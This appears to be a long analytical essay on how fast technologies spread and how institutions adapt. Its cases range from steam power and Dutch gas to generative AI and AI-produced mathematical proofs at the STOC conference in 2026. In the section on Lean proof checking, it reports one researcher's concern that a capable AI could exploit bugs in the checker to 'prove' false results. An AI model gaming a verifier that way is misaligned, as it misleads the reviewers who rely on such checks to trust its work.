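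Waymo's overall safety record looks good. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. But an average over ordinary driving is weak evidence of how safe the cars are around closed roads and police blockades, where a car that misunderstands the situation could hurt many people at once. A regulator looking only at that average might have left the freeways open to Waymo. California restricted the cars after a specific kind of failure, before it caused an injury, and only on the roads where the failure had occurred. By the end of November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops.

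Both cases depend on being able to separate safer uses from riskier ones. A state can limit a prescribing system to acne and a taxi to certain roads. It is much harder to set such limits on a general chatbot that people use for homework, legal advice and programming.

### The five dates

| Date | Generative AI |
|---|---|
| First commercial use | 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 |
| Adoption by half | 2025, by American adults who had used it; early 2026, by employees using AI at work at least a few times a year; not reached by businesses or by weekly use at work |
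| First general rule | January 2023, in China |
| First enforced rule | August 2023, for public chatbots in China |
| Old system at a tenth of its peak | Not reached |

The date for employees comes from Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, which reports that half of them used AI at work in February 2026, for the first time in Gallup's surveys. The institutional lag is about three years, shorter than for cars if one counts only the first rule that officials enforced. Like car registration, that rule does not address most of the later problems. In the European Union, the first fines for makers of general-purpose models became possible six years after GPT-3 went on sale, and the main rules for high-risk uses are still to come.

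The last date is missing partly because it is unclear what to count. Horses and handloom weavers each belonged to one trade, but generative AI competes with parts of many jobs and with older software. The hours people spend writing code or answering customers without AI might be a suitable measure for particular occupations. No survey has yet tracked those hours for long enough to show a peak.

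## Mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026

In early 2026 AI models could solve problems from student contests but few research problems that specialists cared about. By late November they had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. This improvement affected mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, who prove theorems about how much time and memory computations need. Some of their rules changed within weeks, but training, careers and funding have hardly changed yet.

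### Proofs, papers and volunteers

In *Mathematics and AI* (Goldberg, 2026), an Oxford theorist explains that the mathematics profession judges everyone, from doctoral students up, by their record in solving open problems. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, calls solved problems a proxy for human understanding. The proxy worked because people could rarely prove a hard theorem without understanding it.

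Volunteer referees checked the proofs. *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a post on computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, describes a shortage of qualified referees willing to read long, specialised proofs carefully. In theoretical computer science, much of this reviewing happens at yearly conferences. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the most prestigious, received about 800 submissions in 2025 and again in 2026.

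Hiring committees then counted the papers. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a saying that "Deans can't read but they can count" and adds that computer scientists often count too. Researchers responded by publishing the smallest results a conference would accept. Papers list authors alphabetically, so committees could not easily tell who had done what. Even so, theorems were hard enough to prove that the number of papers stayed manageable.

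### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In January the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that the models could solve problems of about contest level, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. In July AI produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture of 1884 in only a few lines. In August Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) still judged that models were nowhere near as capable as experienced mathematicians. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion.

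On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, about 9% of the about 4,000 problems it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that a typical result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. The table describes two of these results and two later ones.

| Date | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Unique Games Conjecture | For many optimisation problems, no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve |
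| 6 October | L = BPL | Random choices add no power to a computer with very little memory |
| 26 October | Local smoothing conjecture | There is a limit to how sharply waves can focus |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | The number of primes up to n differs from a simple prediction by at most about the square root of n |

OpenAI's models proved the first three, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the fourth. The October release had already included a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, with an error of about n^(7/8) instead of n^(1/2). Improving the error to about n^(1/2) took about six weeks. For n = 10^16, ignoring factors that grow more slowly, this reduces the error from 100 trillion to 100 million.

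More results followed within days. On 24 November OpenAI proved that two n-by-n tables of numbers can be multiplied in about n^(9/4) steps, and that no method can do it in substantially fewer, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. The method taught in school takes about n^3 steps.

### Checking without understanding

Many of these proofs come with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author has to spell out every step, and Lean rejects any step that does not follow from the earlier ones by fixed rules. A person still has to check that the statement in Lean matches the theorem, but this can be quick. The weaker result on primes fills a 199-page paper, according to Leech and colleagues, while its statement in Lean takes nine lines.

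AI proofs checked in Lean have held up better than those without a Lean check. OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of its October results, and within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) that nobody had yet retracted an AI result with a Lean certificate, though several without one had failed. Lean has had bugs, and Aaronson wants them fixed urgently because a capable AI could exploit them to "prove" something false.

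People may still learn very little from a checked proof. Goldberg compares reading a Lean proof to being told which foot to lift and where to put it down, so that the walker arrives without learning the route. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines long, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct its ideas.

The ordinary papers are not much easier to read. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help. Her husband, Aaronson, quotes her messages about it in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She says the proof invents a "completely new bizarre code" and that "there's a lot for us to learn from the aliens."

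### New rules for a conference

STOC had published its new rules by 23 September, two weeks before OpenAI's October release. The organisers worried more about ordinary papers than about famous conjectures. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI lets people make progress on important problems without understanding them, which could overwhelm reviewers and leave speakers unable to answer basic questions. Two other theory conferences had just received 50% and 66% more submissions than the year before.

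The table sets the committee's reasons beside possible drawbacks, most of them from Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026).

| Rule | What it tries to protect | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| At most five papers per author | Reviewers' time to discuss each paper | Students with a very active adviser may lose out |
| Named authors | Responsibility for the work, and reviewing without conflicts of interest | Reviewers may be swayed by famous names |
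| Public submissions | Complete papers instead of rushed drafts, and reviewers' freedom to use AI without breaching confidentiality | Authors may hold back early results |
| A video of an author explaining the paper | Talks by people who understand their results | Reviewers may favour fluent English speakers |
| AI allowed for authors and reviewers, with disclosure | Honesty about who or what did the work | Authors may write misleading disclosures |

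STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the video talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits, even though the policy document says reviewers still mainly evaluate the paper. This rule would stop some authors who cannot explain an AI's proof, but it could also lead reviewers to reject a correct and original paper because its author is a nervous speaker.

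Despite the rules, STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in earlier years and slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 that the committee had considered reasonable to expect. There might have been even more without the rules, but a limit of five papers restrains only the most prolific authors and does not reduce submissions from newcomers who submit one paper each. Even with only one reader per paper, each of the committee's 99 members would have to read about 17 papers on average. Watching all the videos would take at least 550 hours. The committee will announce its decisions in February 2027, so nobody knows yet whether the rules improved the selection.

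### Three papers per candidate

According to Fortnow, a group of theory faculty has proposed a similar change to hiring. Committees would consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example by asking them to explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

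The limit of three removes the reward for turning out papers with AI, and the test of understanding makes it harder to take credit for a proof that a model found. The date lets candidates still benefit from work they did before AI could do much of it. But departments can ignore the proposal, and following it takes time. Goldberg's department gets hundreds of applications for each post and cannot interview everyone. When Fortnow chaired a department and asked candidates for a single paper, it was unclear whether every paper was read.

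### Who should explain the proofs?

Mathematicians also disagreed with the AI companies about how to publish the results. On 6 August, Howlett reported complaints about ten results that OpenAI had released the weekend before (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a letter on the "severe misalignment" of AI in their subject. Nine prominent researchers then formed an advisory group and published guidelines for AI companies.

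OpenAI consulted the group before its October release but did not follow all of its advice. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам* (Сизов, 2026), the group's first request was that companies stop testing their models on hard mathematical problems, and OpenAI said openly that it did such testing. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, objected that OpenAI had not explained its procedure or its failure rate. The figure of 4,000 attempted problems partly answers the objection about the failure rate. The objection about procedure still stands for most of the release, since OpenAI published its prompts for only ten proofs.

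OpenAI changed its approach for its next release. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, describes the new manuscripts as "raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand the results, and took their advice on how to release them. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that nobody could follow the proofs, but it leaves most of the explaining to academics while the company gets credit for the discovery.

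Goldberg thinks the companies should simply post their statements and Lean proofs, and that mathematicians should stop rewarding people mainly for solved problems. Goldberg expects AI solutions to dominate mathematics for about 20 years, after which the world will again need people with new ideas. That forecast already looks doubtful. The essay, which Goldberg stopped editing in early October, assumes that really deep problems will take decades and that AI cannot supply the key ideas. The Riemann hypothesis was solved weeks later, and Moshkovitz saw a new construction in the Unique Games proof. The argument for training people to understand mathematics is stronger, because it would hold even if AI solved every open problem.

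### Why the conference changed before the universities

STOC could act quickly because it is small and can set its own rules without a legislature. Its committee debated and voted on the rules, and the conference's steering committee approved them. The people who made the rules belong to the community they affect. The conference writes a new call for papers every year, so it can drop a bad rule after one round. The committee calls the rules experiments, much as Collingridge would have advised.

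It also helped that results were easy to check. Lean can verify whether a proof is correct, so mathematicians did not have to spend years arguing about whether AI could do their work. Few other professions have such a test. STOC's reviewers still had to judge whether a paper was interesting and whether its authors understood it, which Lean cannot do.

Training is harder to change. A doctoral student may spend four years on a problem that, Goldberg warns, a new model could solve in minutes. Supervisors therefore struggle to find suitable problems, and some young mathematicians are leaving. Teaching material ages quickly too. Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026) introduces a textbook of more than 500 pages. Two of its topics were already "a bit outdated" in November, and the Unique Games Conjecture had become a theorem.

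Academic careers still depend on papers. In *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, siddevic describes deciding against a postdoctoral job after finishing a PhD, partly because papers were starting to count for less in academia. Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) reports hiring cuts and freezes outside the richer universities, and falling enrolment in computer science. AI is only one cause, alongside visa policy, strained budgets and a shrinking number of young people. The post adds that Congress could restore National Science Foundation research grants, but that this could take years.

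### The X-curve and the five dates

The regime here is the system in which people prove theorems, publish them and are hired according to how many papers they have. Optimisation came first, when STOC used a version of Google's Gemini model to offer automated feedback on submissions to its 2026 conference, as Kelk (2025) noted in *theoretical computer science / STOC automated reviews*. The results of the following summer and the surge in submissions then destabilised the system. It has not broken down, since conferences still select papers and universities still hire. The three-paper limit is at most a proposal for phasing out one habit.

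The rising line is uneven. AI's production of proofs has accelerated sharply, while new ways to judge and train mathematicians are still experiments.

| Date | AI-generated proofs |
|---|---|
| First commercial use | Summer 2026, for models that researchers could ask to solve open problems |
| Adoption by half | Unknown |
| First general rule | September 2026, for STOC authors |
| First enforced rule | November 2026, for STOC authors |
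| Old system at a tenth of its peak | Not reached |

The institutional lag is only a few months, but this applies the definition loosely, because a conference's rules are not laws and bind only the people who submit to it. The lag would be six years if counted from GPT-3 in 2020. Disclosures in STOC submissions could soon give a first estimate of the second date, at least among authors who report their AI use honestly.

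## What the cases share and how fast each one moved

The table collects the five dates for all six cases. Steam power and power looms have separate rows because they spread at different times.

| Case | First commercial use | Adoption by half | First general rule | First enforced rule | Old system at a tenth of its peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power, Britain | 1776 | Soon after 1830 | 1802 | 1833 | Not by 1907 |
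| Power looms, Britain | About 1803 | About 1831 | 1802 | 1833 | Mid-1850s |
| Factory electricity, US | About 1883 | About 1918 | 1887 | By 1907 | 1939 |
| Motor vehicles, US | 1896 | About 1917, by share of road vehicles | 1901 | 1901 | About 1930, off farms |
| Natural gas, Netherlands | 1963 | 1965–1968 | 1810 | Before the first sale | 1974, by Dutch coal mined |
| Generative AI | 2020 | 2025, by American adults who had used it | January 2023, in China | August 2023, in China | Not reached |
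| AI-generated proofs | Summer 2026 | Unknown | September 2026, at one conference | November 2026, at one conference | Not reached |

### Speed and order

Steam took about 55 years to reach half adoption, power looms 28, factory motors 35, motor vehicles 21, and Dutch gas and generative AI no more than about five each. Newer technologies mostly spread faster, but factory motors arrived 80 years after the power loom and took longer. How much users had to change explains these differences better than when each technology arrived. Dutch households kept their gas connections and chatbot users kept their phones, while factory owners switching to motors often needed a new building.

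Wesche and Hendriks describe a similar trade-off between speed and depth in today's green technologies. Electric cars and solar panels are spreading quickly but leave most of the surrounding system in place. Car sharing and whole-house renovation would change more of it but have stayed small.

The institutional lag fell from 57 years for steam to about three for generative AI, but it is a poor measure of how well governments kept up. Car registration and China's security checks on chatbots were fairly easy to introduce and did not deal with most of the harm. The wait for a rule against the worst harm hardly shrank. It was 57 years from Watt's engine to paid factory inspectors, 72 from the first American car sales to national safety standards, and 51 from the first sale of Groningen gas to a safety limit on production. Some of that time passed before anyone knew of the harm. The Dutch wait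 was 28 years if counted from the first public warning about earthquakes in 1986. People can identify the worst harm only in hindsight, so nobody can measure this wait for AI yet.

The old systems declined at different stages of their replacements' spread. Handloom weavers had lost more than half their earnings by the time power looms wove a tenth of Britain's cotton cloth, and coal had lost most of its share of Dutch energy before gas supplied even 5%. Overcrowding in the trade had already weakened handloom weaving, and cheap oil had already weakened coal. Steam engines in American factories and horses in American cities declined as their replacements spread. Water power in Britain and horses on American farms lasted for decades after an alternative was available.

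For workers, whether help arrived before the breakdown mattered more than how fast the change came. Dutch miners had pensions and wage subsidies before most of the mines closed. The weavers lost their old protections before their trade collapsed and got no new ones for a generation.

### Measurements across many countries

Six cases are too few to establish a trend. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) puts the average lag at 45 years. Their earlier working paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) put it at 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39.

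Few countries recorded when a technology first arrived, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the way its use grew. In simplified form, with the notation of later studies, the curve they fitted is

y = a + ct + k ln(t − v − D)

Here y is the logarithm of a measure such as the number of trucks or the amount of electricity produced, t is the year, v is the year of invention, and D is the adoption lag. The constant a sets the height of the curve, c is a steady trend, and k sets the strength of the early burst of growth. The last term adds k/(t − v − D) to growth each year, which is ten times as much one year after the technology arrives as ten years after. If use is growing very fast but its growth is slowing sharply, the technology probably arrived recently.

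The 2008 paper found that newer technologies had shorter lags throughout the two centuries, so the trend began long before computers or post-war globalisation. In a separate study, Comin and Hobijn linked faster adoption to education, the type of government, openness to trade and experience with earlier technologies.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The averages for single technologies range from 117 years for mechanical spindles to 6 for the internet, with electricity at 49, cars at 39 and personal computers at 14. Differences between technologies explain about twice as much of the variation as differences between countries do.

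Some of these lags depend heavily on the data. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973 and find a lag of 37 years, although a New York company was running electric taxis in 1897. That lag ends in 2010, the first year of their data on electric cars, so it may reflect when the record began rather than when the cars arrived. Recent lags are also short partly because the data end in 2023. For example, 4G mobile networks date from 2009, so no country can have a lag of more than 14 years for them. The acceleration is probably real, since many older technologies had decades in which long lags could have shown up, but its exact size is doubtful.

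A technology can reach a country after a short lag and still be used little there. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), by Comin and Mestieri, separates when a technology arrives from how intensively a country then uses it. In the formula, the lag D moves the curve sideways, while low intensity reduces a, which lowers the whole curve. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use a typical technology about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Their figures imply only about 24% for cars and 44% for the internet.

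For 4G the figure is 135%, which Fink and colleagues present as evidence that poorer countries can leap ahead. However, their data count everyone within reach of a 4G network, whether or not they use it. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies don't follow a logistic S-curve when the measure includes how much each adopter uses them.

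These studies and the five dates therefore measure different things. The adoption lag measures how long a technology took to spread from one country to another, while the date when half of a country had adopted it measures its spread within that country. Both kinds of spread became faster, but neither measure shows how long a society took to reorganise.

### The dispute over energy transitions

In 2016, researchers debated a similar problem in the journal *Energy Research & Social Science*. Benjamin Sovacool's *How long will it take?* presented ten quick changes in energy use. Sovacool counted the years each fuel or device took to grow from 1% to 25% of its market. Bottled cooking gas took three years in Indonesia, natural gas took ten in the Netherlands, and nuclear power took 11 in France.

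Vaclav Smil, a historian of energy, thought such cases gave too hopeful a picture of what large economies could do. By his figures, coal took about 60 years to grow from 5% of the world's energy supply around 1840 to half around 1900. Roger Fouquet, an economic historian, studied 14 transitions in British heating, power, transport and lighting. On average, they took more than 100 years from invention to dominance, and the diffusion phase alone took nearly 50.

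In *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons*, Arnulf Grübler, Charlie Wilson and Gregory Nemet objected that Sovacool had measured the cases with inconsistent start dates, end dates and boundaries. Counting from 1% of the market leaves out the earlier years of experiments, and replacing one device is a smaller change than rebuilding a national energy system. Sovacool and Frank Geels replied that most past transitions had happened without anyone trying to hurry them, so their pace sets no limit on a transition that governments pursue deliberately.

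The Dutch switch to natural gas shows how much these choices matter.

| What one counts | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion of household appliances | 1963 | 1968 | 5 |
| Gas from about 1% to 25% of national energy supply | About 1960 | About 1971 | 11 |
| Discovery of the field to the near end of Dutch coal mining | 1959 | 1974 | 15 |
| First sale to central heating in half of homes | 1963 | 1980 | 17 |

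The second row is an estimate from Molkenboer's energy figures, and it nearly matches Sovacool's ten years. None of the four rows is wrong, and which one to use depends on the purpose. The first is the right one for planning a pipeline, while the last shows when people began to live differently.

On a logistic curve, the rise from 1% to 25%, which Sovacool measures, takes about a fifth less time than the usual measure, the rise from 10% to 90%. With a growth rate of b, the first takes 3.5/b years and the second 4.4/b. American cars took 12.3 years to go from 10% to 90%, so Sovacool's method would give 9.8. The choice of percentages therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement, most of which comes from the early years and the size of the system.

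Much of the dispute arises because the two sides are timing different things. Sovacool showed that one country can replace one fuel quickly, while Smil showed that the world as a whole had never changed its main fuel quickly. The reply from Sovacool and Geels is harder to judge. The Dutch government deliberately sped up its switch, but it was copying a system that already worked in American cities. Deliberate effort may help less when nobody has built the new system yet.

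### Counting rules instead of products

Researchers still lack a common measure of speed. *The acceleration of low-carbon transitions* (2025) distinguishes economic, technological, business, policy and cultural dimensions. In *The need for speed*, Yang, Andersen and Sovacool point out that writers use "acceleration" in several senses without saying which one they mean.

Yang and Schot (2025), in *Exploring thresholds for a double acceleration movement in sustainability transitions*, propose measuring changes in rules instead of the number of products sold. By rules they mean the laws, policies, norms and habits that shape a system. Transformative Investment's *Navigating the acceleration of transitions* (2025) explains their method. Rules are hard to observe directly, so Yang and Schot track whether governments, companies and citizens have come to share expectations. They also define five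 thresholds. The first two have to come early, and the other three can progress in parallel.

Transformative Investment gives the example of China, where expectations shifted from coal being inevitable to renewables being the future. However, several of its milestones for China are still figures about products rather than expectations. Wind power passed 16% of new generating capacity by 2012, and more than half of new cars sold in 2024 were electric. An expectation is also weaker evidence than a rule. For example, European companies expected the AI Act's high-risk rules to start in August 2026, but lawmakers then postponed them.

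Even so, the proposal would change the timing or speed of several cases. American car sales accelerated after the Model T appeared in 1908, but the decisive years for rules were the mid-1920s, when cities copied the Los Angeles traffic code. The Dutch move to gas would be dated earlier by rules than by use, because the main agreements were in place by 1963. Generative AI would look much slower if measured by rules than by the number of people who have tried it.

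I think researchers should keep both measures, the count of rules and the count of products, and report the gap between them. Counting only rules would leave out the handloom weavers, whose livelihood collapsed while Parliament was still removing the old rules. Pedestrians lost the use of the street, and a count of products alone would not show that.

### Who adapts

Economy-wide averages can hide the difference between workers who lose a job and people who never enter that trade. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied the two groups separately. In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Most operators were young, and they connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next 20 years, AT&T, the dominant telephone company, introduced dial telephones and mechanical switches in exchanges serving over half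 of the network.

AT&T switched most small and medium-sized cities to dialling in a single step, but in different years, so the cities could be compared. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used census records for 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had switched by 1940. They linked the census to family trees on a genealogy website so that they could follow women whose surnames changed when they married. They compared operators with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods.

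After a city switched, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80%. The women who already had these jobs did worse than operators in cities that had not switched:

- Ten years later, they were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators.
- Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all.
- Those who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

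Few displaced operators found other jobs in the telephone industry. A government survey from the time, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, followed 78 of them. After a year, the telephone company had re-employed 18 and other employers had hired 33, many at lower wages and after a spell without work.

Young women who reached working age after the switch fared better. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by about 1.5 percentage points, while the share in secretarial work rose by about 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. The share of young women with a job did not measurably change, but the estimate is too imprecise to confidently rule out a loss as large as the drop in operator jobs. The youngest women moved more often into restaurant work, which paid less.

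Feigenbaum and Gross think that employers found new uses for the young women who were now available. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Adjustment was harder in cities that depended on manufacturing and had lost demand in the Great Depression. This suggests that new work depends on local conditions and does not automatically follow when a technology removes old work.

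The burden fell on different age groups in other cases. In the Limburg mines, public money protected most existing workers, while the next generation faced unemployment. Generative AI seems closer to Limburg so far, because the employment gap has appeared among people aged 22 to 25 and not among their experienced colleagues, so the telephone study offers today's graduates little reassurance. The difference may arise because a dial exchange removed an entire job in one night, whereas employers using AI can keep their experienced staff and hire fewer beginners.

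### The Dutch council's comparison

The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the Dutch cabinet on long-term questions, tried to draw advice from the history of technology in its 2021 report on AI. *Mission AI* (Prins, Sheikh and colleagues, 2021) summarises the argument and calls AI a "system technology", like the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. The idea is close to a general-purpose technology, but the council chose a new term to emphasise the effects on society as a whole.

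The council identified five tasks that societies face when such a technology arrives. The examples below come from the WRR's final chapter.

| Task | Question | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Demystification | What is the technology? | People expected trains and the telegraph to bring world peace |
| Contextualisation | How will it work in practice? | Cars needed petrol stations and a road network |
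| Engagement | Who should take part? | Changes to roads pushed out people without cars, who were mainly poorer |
| Regulation | What rules does it need? | Number plates, driving tests, insurance and seat belts came one after another |
| Positioning | Where does the country stand internationally? | Railways helped Prussia to defeat France in 1870–1871 |

The WRR points out that nobody could have written the full list of car rules when the first cars appeared, so a government should expect to keep adding rules for a long time. It also warns that if a government waits too long, others will decide how society uses the technology, and their decisions may be almost impossible to reverse. In the United States in the 1920s, for example, the car industry helped write the street rules that cities adopted.

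The five tasks work well as a checklist, but they come without dates or a way to tell when a task is finished. In its own attempt at demystification, the council listed as a myth the idea that AI could eventually match or exceed all human capabilities. That idea no longer looks like a myth, since a mathematician used AI models to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Comparing AI with electricity can help a government see what work lies ahead, but it cannot establish a limit on what AI will be able to do.

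### The problem with finished cases

The four historical cases all end with the new technology in place, which is partly why they make good case studies. They leave out technologies that failed, such as Concorde, which carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003 and had no successor when it retired. Even the successful cases contain failed forecasts, such as Dutch planners' belief that nuclear power would soon replace gas.

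Leaving out failures also distorts the measured speed. Suppose ten technologies go on sale in the same year. Three reach half of their likely users after 20 years, three after 60 years, and four never do. A historian looking back after 40 years will find three successes that took 20 years on average, while one looking back after 80 years will find six that took 40 years on average. Neither average includes the four failures. The large datasets have the same problem, because Fink and colleagues deliberately chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted.

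The choice of countries adds another bias. Britain, the United States and the Netherlands were rich, with investors and governments that could pay for new systems. Fink and colleagues find that advanced economies typically adopted technologies 20 to 80 years before the global average. The transitions in the opening table were therefore probably faster than those in most of the world.

Some of the successes also owed a lot to luck. The Dutch mines began to close during a labour shortage, and the same plan might have failed in the early 1980s, when jobs were scarce. Young women in American cities could move into offices partly because office work was growing.

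Time to learn may have mattered even more. The British Parliament had decades to correct its first factory acts, and American manufacturers had decades to redesign their factories around motors. These societies may have adapted because they had good institutions, or because slow change gave them time for several failed attempts. We cannot separate the two explanations using these cases, because none combined rapid adoption with deep reorganisation. Dutch gas spread quickly but changed little in most homes at first. The factory system changed far more, but over most of a century. Cars came closest to combining the two, yet Americans were still rebuilding their cities around them 50 years after cars had replaced horses.

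## Whether much faster capability change breaks the historical pattern

AI might bring both rapid adoption and deep reorganisation, and researchers disagree about what would happen if it did. Some expect people and organisations to set the pace of change, as they did with electricity. Others expect AI to improve so fast that this pattern no longer holds.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for continuity in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because a new capability has to pass through four stages first. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations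 and laws adapt.

Each stage can only go so fast. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours because its mistakes hurt nobody. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data. This took more than two decades because they could not safely put large numbers of unreliable cars on the road.

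Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people experience AI's benefits and harms when somebody deploys it, so faster progress in the laboratory does not by itself bring faster effects. They add that even a breakthrough tomorrow should not make readers more sceptical of their view. This makes their view hard to refute with test scores, so the main way to test it is with evidence from outside the laboratory. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

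The roboticist Rodney Brooks also expects slow effects, and in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026) he warns that people make bad forecasts by jumping between time scales. A research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid demonstration. Improvements may then arrive every six months or so, and publicity can grow very quickly. But mass adoption typically takes 20 years or more, even for software, which costs nothing to copy. Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991, was well known among computer science students within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012.

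Twenty years is too long for people's first use of generative AI, because more than half of American adults had tried it within about five years of its first sale. Twenty years may still be about right for companies that have to rebuild their work around AI, since most have not done so.

In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor helped to launch STABL, a non-profit that studies how societies adapt to AI. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) criticises two opposite mistakes. One is to assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, will remove every obstacle. The other is to treat existing professions and rules as fixed and insist that AI must fit them. STABL's founders value institutions as a source of stability but think they need "serious reforms". For example, they accept that clinical trials limit how quickly new drugs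 reach patients, but ask whether regulators could make testing faster, perhaps by using more computer simulation.

The call for reform improves the argument because slow institutions, though they may give workers time to adjust, also delay new treatments and the rules that would protect people from harm.

### A century of progress in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse make the opposite case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They start with how fast research effort is growing. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers needed to match it, is growing at least 25-fold a year. More efficient models let the same hardware run about ten times as many copies each year, and the amount of hardware grows about 2.5-fold.

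This growth matters little while AI does only a small share of research. But if AI's contribution reached that of the world's roughly ten million human researchers, a year later it would equal that of 250 million, and total research effort would have grown about 13-fold.

More research does not bring proportionally more progress, and MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this with a standard formula from growth economics:

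g = αS^λ / A^β

Here g is the growth rate of technology, S is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time often duplicate work. A hundred times the effort then makes technology grow about 32 times as fast. They set β at 2.4 because people tend to find the easy ideas first. With these values, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce as much progress as a century at the usual rate. In their conservative scenario, it grows by a factor of ten million, enough for more than three centuries of progress.

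Much research depends on laboratories, machines and slow experiments, which may limit how much AI can speed it up. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could plan experiments much better, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics or computer science could offset slow ones in medicine. But that average does not help much with predicting social change. AI has already transformed the production of mathematical proofs, and few people outside mathematics have had to change how they live.

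More importantly, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept in a footnote that the case is no longer clear if extra researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel. The same ten-million-fold increase would then make technology grow by about 20% a year, only a little above the 15% needed for a tenfold acceleration, and this estimate ignores that ideas get harder to find.

Their argument about institutions does not need such extreme numbers. They imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast while people think at their normal speed. This would be like living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

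However, inventions also spread more slowly when people are slow to adapt. A company that needs five years to retrain its staff will still need five years if its software improves twenty times in that period instead of twice. The gap between technology and institutions is therefore most dangerous when a technology can have large effects without many people adopting it.

### The AI 2027 reply

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research within a few years. Its creators later responded to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had cited the failure of a hospital tool as a reason why careful institutions adopt AI slowly. The tool was meant to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. The response, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the boldest users set the pace. While hospitals debated official tools, many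 doctors started asking ChatGPT, and one study found that 76% had used it for clinical decisions.

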